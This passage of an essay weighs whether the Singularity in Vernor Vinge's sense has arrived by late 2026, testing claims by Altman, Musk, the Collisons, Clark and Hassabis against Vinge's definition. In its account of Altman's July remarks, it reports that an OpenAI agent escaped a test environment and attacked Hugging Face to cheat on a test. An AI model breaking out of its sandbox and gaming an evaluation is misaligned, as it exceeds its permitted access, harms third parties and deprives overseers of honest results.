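Governments could also try to stop AI at a chosen level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on November 30, 2026, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

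A law that limited AI to human level would prevent a Singularity through AI for as long as everyone obeyed it. OpenAI's proposal allows superintelligence within limits, so the Singularity as Vinge defined it would still happen, though perhaps slowly enough for people to check each step.

A limit relative to people could also rise a long way. A week after publishing the proposal, Altman said that the limit need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. If the limit rose as people got smarter, both people and machines could end up far smarter than anyone alive today. The Singularity would then have happened even though the law had kept machines close to people the whole time.

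Any such law needs a measure of how far AI is ahead of people, which is hard to define when AI is far better at mathematics and worse at some office work. It also needs everyone to comply. At the 1998 symposium, the science-fiction writer David Brin described a society that discourages exploration that might lead to a singularity. Vinge thought this society was very like Stent's golden age and suspected that it would have its "ups and downs". Elsewhere in his replies, he imagined two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good, and expected them to take very big chances in the last hours of the race. A government that thought this way would have a strong motive to break an agreed limit.

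### A Singularity without AGI

If genetic changes produced people who were far better than anyone alive today in nearly every field, while the best AI was still a collection of narrow tools, superhuman minds would exist without AGI. Vinge's phrase "create (or become)" covers this case. Progress might still be slow at first. If each improvement had to wait for a new generation to grow up and become scientists, improvements would come about 25 years apart.

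Vinge's criterion was ability, regardless of ancestry, so by that standard the human era would have ended even though these people would presumably still call themselves human. People without the changes would find events about as hard to follow as if the superhuman minds were machines.

A human-machine network is harder to judge, because people already do much of their thinking with computers. Sanders reports that Altman pointed to new companies in which two or three founders direct a huge fleet of AI agents. These founders can do far more than they could alone, but so can a founder with a hundred employees. Vinge's third route requires a link between person and computer so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent, and managing a large workforce doesn't meet that standard.

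Alpöge and Claude came closer in November 2026 with their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had managed alone. To bring about the Singularity, a network would have to exceed people in nearly every field. It might do so without an AGI if its human members supplied the general knowledge and judgement that its machines lacked.

### Whether uploaded minds count as AGI

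In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a future in which people scan human brains and run the copies on computers. He calls the copies ems, short for emulations. An accurate em would think like the person it was copied from and remember that person's life.

Definitions based on performance would generally count ems as AGI. An em of a well-educated adult should get full marks on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. An em of an average worker would be less likely to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans, although it might if it worked much faster.

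The main reason not to count ems (emulated human brains) as AGI is that nobody would have designed their intelligence. Engineers would have copied it from a brain, perhaps without understanding how the brain produces thought. But nobody fully understands how today's language models work either, and that isn't usually why people decline to call them AGI.

It is less clear how anyone would improve ems (brain emulations) than other kinds of human-level AI. As Chalmers pointed out, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy cleverer. The argument that AGI would soon lead to strongly superhuman AI is therefore weaker if the first AGI is an em. It would be stronger if engineers learned to edit or merge ems, which Vinge thought might be possible.

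An em that ran a thousand times faster than a human would be weakly superhuman, experiencing a year in less than nine hours. Hanson expects an economy of ems to grow far faster than today's. If ems count as AGI, this is a case of AGI causing very fast change without any improvement in the quality of thought. If they don't, the same events are a weak kind of Singularity without AGI.

### Nanotechnology, and superhuman minds with a known goal

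Bostrom and Vinge agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a Singularity. If machines could assemble any object from molecules within minutes but people still had to design it, engineering projects would go faster, with design remaining the slow step. Factories that could copy themselves might also make output grow explosively for a while. People could reasonably call this a singularity with a small "s", but Vinge expected the growth to level off once the designs became too complex for people to produce.

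Nanotechnology might also give researchers computers powerful enough to run a superhuman mind. Nanotechnology would then have helped cause the Singularity, but like AGI, it would still not be the same thing.

Suppose a superintelligence exists and everyone knows it is trying to end malaria, as its makers intended. People could confidently predict that malaria will end. Vinge once suggested something similar, that after the Singularity humans might be able to attain any goal they could state, as long as they could objectively measure success. He then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

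Vinge evidently didn't think superhuman minds would make every result unpredictable. The malaria case should count as a Singularity because a superhuman mind exists, even though people can predict the most important thing it will do. They might still be unable to predict its method or what else it would discover on the way.

Knowing the goal might not give people control either. Altman and Brockman, whom Faisal quotes, write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." For example, if people changed their minds about a project after it had begun, they would need to understand what the AI had already started, or trust its explanation, to stop the project safely.

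### Altman's three statements

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence, Altman describes humanity as "close to building digital superintelligence". By Altman's account, then, superintelligence did not yet exist, and the Singularity in Vinge's sense had not happened. Altman did write that ChatGPT was in some sense more powerful than any human who had ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it. A very popular encyclopedia could have that kind of influence too.

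Most of the essay is about acceleration. Altman described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and wrote that better tools would speed up science and robots would build more robots. He called the process "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is close to Kurzweil's view, but it fits badly with the essay's opening sentence, because a smooth exponential has no point that could serve as an event horizon.

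Altman also made forecasts for individual years, which would be pointless if he meant that nobody can predict what happens past the horizon. He expected systems that could find novel insights to arrive in 2026, and they did. He mentioned AGI only in passing, when he recalled how strange it would have sounded in 2020 to expect "something close to AGI by 2025".

Fortune (2025) interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that people on social media hotly debated the claim. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected mainly to the word "gentle". He thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it very clearly would not be.

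In July 2026, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a test, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, similarly wrote that Altman's argument was about the feedback loop between AI and the people building it, and did not require AI to be smarter than humans at every task.

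By December, Altman was saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, this put the event back into the future. He may simply have been speaking loosely on both occasions, but the subject had also changed. In December he was talking about something much closer to Vinge's idea, models that would become much smarter than people and invent things that had been impossible before, such as new chips or perhaps nanobots.

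Altman also said it was hard to have strong intuitions about what such models could do or how quickly. He wanted limits on how far they could get ahead of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge's strong claim was that superhuman intelligence itself makes such predictions impossible. Altman instead treated the loss of predictability as a matter of degree and thought people could choose how much to accept. He called himself a natural-born tech accelerationist and said he regretted reaching this conclusion, but he was not very confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well for people.

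### What the others meant

Elon Musk has said at least twice that the singularity has begun. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). In July he posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including the attack on Hugging Face. He did not define the term in either remark. The context of the second suggests that he meant rapid progress, but it is unclear from his words whether he thought superhuman minds already existed.

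In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Kahn reports that, from January, the number of companies formed through Stripe's service more than doubled and new sign-ups rose by 50 percent from a year earlier. The median new customer of 2026 was also earning 50 percent more revenue than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

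These figures are good evidence that something changed for young companies that use Stripe. They are weaker evidence about the whole economy, because Stripe's customers are unusually likely to work in software and to adopt AI early. They also measure only speed. A sudden rise in the number of businesses could come from AI tools that are useful but well below human level, and Vinge would not have called such a rise the Singularity. The Collisons described the term as "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

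Clark quoted Vinge in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17 (text in Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He defined the singularity as a future in which AI advances science and technology so quickly that humans struggle to keep up, and said there was "convincing evidence that it has now begun". His evidence included AI systems that had contributed central insights to mathematical proofs, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely.

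The Vinge passage Clark chose starts, "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's own definition leaves out this condition and keeps only the rapid progress that Vinge expected to follow from it. Much of his evidence also doesn't show greater-than-human intelligence. He said, for instance, that AI was better than the vast majority of software engineers, which implies that some engineers were still better than AI. He also pictured a human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, which would make more sense if the AIs were about as capable as people than if they were far more capable.

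Clark also put much of the acceleration in the future. He told his audience to expect the pace of science as a whole to increase "in the coming years", and in his introduction to the printed text he wrote of the "early stages" of the singularity. A reader could accept nearly all his evidence and still think he was describing the approach to Vinge's Singularity.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Kahn. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he also told an audience at Stanford's business school that the change would be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. That comparison describes change in the world. The foothills remark implies that the singularity is still to come, which is compatible with Vinge's definition if Hassabis uses "singularity" to mean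 the creation of superhuman minds.

### The replies

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack on Hugging Face was not evidence of a singularity. He thought a singularity would require AI to escape human control, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models had been trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

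Jackson was right about the incident, but his standard is different from Vinge's. Vinge's definition did not include loss of control, though his forecast probably did, since he expected that a superhuman mind would not remain humanity's tool. A computer worm can escape its makers' control and keep itself going without being intelligent, and a superhuman mind might do exactly what people asked.

Mullick reports a second objection, that people still set the objectives of AI systems, build the infrastructure and evaluate the results. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI already improves itself without human help. Anthropic's own estimates support it, since the company estimated that Claude led only about a quarter of its research in August. The objection is weaker against the more modest claim, which Altman made in 2025, that an early form of the self-improvement loop exists.

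Sanders writes that many researchers expect limits on computing power and energy, and the complexity of the real world, to prevent a fast takeoff soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He argues that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. His forecast fits Vinge's range, which runs to the end of 2030, even though he rejects the claim that AGI has arrived.

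### The present by Vinge's standard

Under Vinge's standard, the Singularity had not happened by early December 2026. The best public models were still unreliable at some ordinary office work, so they did not exceed people in nearly every field. A stronger unreleased model might change that judgement, but none of the speakers described a model that met his standard.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting it. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that some mathematicians expect to need months or years to work through the proofs. Progress has become much harder for people to follow, as Vinge predicted in his milder claim. This is partly because of superhuman ability and partly because of the volume of work. A thousand good human mathematicians publishing at once could also have produced a backlog.

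Vinge also expected superhuman minds to speed up progress in general. Clark's examples from biology and robotics suggest how this might begin, but Anthropic said in August that it did not believe AI had doubled even the pace of its own research. Slow progress would not rule out a Singularity in Vinge's sense, but it leaves people who define the singularity by its speed with less evidence for it than they suggest.

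None of the speakers equates the start of the singularity with the arrival of AGI. Within five months, OpenAI's leaders put the two events in both orders. In July, Altman said the singularity had begun but AGI was still a little way off. In September, Brockman announced the AGI era, and in December, Altman described the singularity as a little way off.

Hassabis comes closest to treating AGI as the dividing line. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in October he expected it within two to three years. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives", which makes AGI the deadline for putting safeguards in place. But people could sensibly want safeguards ready before the danger develops, so his deadline doesn't require the Singularity to begin on the day AGI arrives. Genewein,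 also at Google DeepMind, treats superintelligence as a later stage.
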